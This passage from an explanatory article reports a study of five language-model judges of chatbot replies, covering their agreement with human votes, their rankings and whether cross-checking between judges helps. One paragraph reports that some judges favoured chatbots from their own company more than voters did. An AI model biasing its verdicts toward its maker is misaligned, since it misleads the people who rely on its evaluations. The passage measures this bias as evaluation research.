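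They also suggested validating automatic metrics against a system's practical outcomes instead of ratings of dialogue quality. For example, researchers can test students before and after they use a tutoring system, or measure how often people follow a recommendation system's advice. But casual conversation rarely has such a clear outcome. The report acknowledged that nobody had yet shown that relying on correlation with human ratings leads researchers to wrong conclusions about which metrics are better.

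### Five judges and nine newer chatbots

In their November 2026 study, Han and Kim gave judges the same requests and replies that the voters saw, which avoids one of JuStRank's limitations. Five judges evaluated 4,000 single-turn comparisons among nine chatbots from 2025. Each judge saw every pair of replies in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its two verdicts differed. They measured agreement with individual votes using Cohen's kappa.

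| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Kendall correlation with human ranking | Pairs in the same order, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 21 |

The researchers registered a prediction that the median Kendall correlation would be above 0.8, but it was 0.67. The 95% intervals are wide because there were only nine chatbots. They run from about 0.69 to 0.96 for the two best judges and from 0.22 to 0.88 for the next two. GPT-6 Luna ran with reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result.

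Judges that agreed more with single votes also tended to rank the chatbots better, unlike in JuStRank, but five judges are too few to establish a pattern. Even the best judge had a low kappa, partly because each vote is one visitor's opinion. For judges of search results, *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends measuring agreement on single items as well as between rankings.

The larger Claude models agreed with the voters less than the small one did, perhaps because they give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do. This explanation cannot be tested with Han and Kim's data, but lower agreement alone does not make the larger models worse judges of quality.

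As judges, Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured chatbots from their own company more than voters did, while Haiku favoured its own company's chatbots less. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine, but Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 ranked it fourth. Such preferences are hard to measure. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) identified a flaw in the usual tests of self-preference and estimated that correcting it could reduce measurement error by 89.6%.

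Collecting more verdicts did not make up for a judge poorly suited to the task. Voters had a clear preference in 23 pairs of chatbots. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably reproduced that preference in 22 of the pairs with only 25 verdicts per pair. With up to 100 verdicts per pair, Sonnet still failed to do so on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and GPT-6 Luna on 16. Han and Kim suggest collecting a small set of human votes to find out which judge suits the task.

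Developers without human votes sometimes check a judge's result with a judge from another company. This helped only when one of the judges was poor. GPT-6 Luna gave a statistically significant result for 14 of the 23 pairs, and 7 of those results were right. Keeping only the results that Haiku also gave left 8, of which 7 were right. Haiku and Flash-Lite each got 22 of the 23 pairs right and got the same pair wrong, so requiring them to agree removed no errors.

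*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) attributes part of the agreement between language-model judges to a shared preference for superficial features of a reply. Han and Kim also cite a September 2026 analysis by the Arena team, in which twelve models judged 1,460 comparisons. When all twelve chose the same reply, the human voter had chosen it in only 60.6% of cases. Some of the remaining 39.4% must be unusual or careless votes, but each comparison had only one vote, so nobody can tell how many.
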